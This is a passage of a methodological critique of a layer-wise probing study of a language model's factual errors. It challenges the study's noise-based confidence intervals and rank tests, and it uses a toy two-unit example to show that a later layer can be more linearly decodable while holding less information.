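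Chen and colleagues give narrow 95% confidence intervals for these peaks, such as layers 44 to 46 for authors and 62 to 64 for titles. To compute them, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the finished curve of AUCs, noted which layer was highest, and repeated this 10,000 times. They describe the noise as a way to break ties. They call the results bootstrap intervals, but they did not resample any topics or references.

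This procedure doesn't measure sampling error. The difference between two layers' noise has a standard deviation of 0.0014, so a layer whose AUC is 0.004 below the peak almost never has the highest AUC once noise is included. The intervals therefore list the layers that came within a few thousandths of the peak in this data set. They would have been much wider with noise of 0.01, and the noise level wasn't based on the data.

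The real uncertainty is probably larger. Even with 1,000 independent test references, half of them wrong, an AUC of 0.935 would have a standard error of about 0.008. Errors at neighbouring layers partly cancel when the layers are compared, but the added noise was not an estimate of the remaining error. The test references also came from only ten topics, and the share of titles the model got right ranged from almost none on some topics to over 90% on others.

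Their other tests have a similar limitation. The rank correlations between depth and AUC treat the layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers are nearly identical, and the p-values don't show whether new topics would give the same curves. To find out, they could resample whole topics, refit the probes at all layers on each draw, and record the peak. The curve for venues is flat, and the interval for its peak runs from layer 4 to layer 48 even with the tiny noise. For a curve like this, a list of all the layers that a paired test can't distinguish from the best one would be more informative. The rise of 0.043 for authors may well be real, but the location of its peak is much less certain.

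### Easier to decode without more information

When accuracy rises with depth, the later layer holds information about the input in a more usable form. As Alain and Bengio pointed out, a whole layer can't contain more information about the input than the one before it. A small example shows how information can become more usable even as some of it is lost.

Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂. u₁ is 1 if a sentence is about Toronto and −1 if it is about Tokyo. u₂ is 1 if the sentence places the city in Canada and −1 if it places the city in Japan. The sentence is true when u₁ = u₂. The next layer has two units that compute max(0, u₁ + u₂) and max(0, −u₁ − u₂).

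| Statement | Label | First layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada. | true | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (−1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Toronto is in Japan. | false | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Tokyo is in Canada. | false | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the first layer, both classes have a mean of (0, 0), and any weighted sum of the units has an AUC of 0.5. In the next layer, the sum of the units is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, so the AUC is 1. But the two false statements now have the same pattern, so if all four statements are equally common, the information about which one the network received falls from 2 bits to 1.5. A linear layer couldn't have separated the classes, since it leaves the Mahalanobis distance between them unchanged or reduces it.

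Most studies record the pattern at one token. Attention copies information between tokens, so the last token can contain more information about the sentence at layer 12 than at layer 5, although layer 12 as a whole can't contain more than layer 5. A rise in accuracy at that token may mean that the network computed something new, or only that it copied information there from the relevant words. Probing the other tokens at layer 5 would help to distinguish the two. If a probe can already read the label from the token that names the country, the later layers mainly moved the information.
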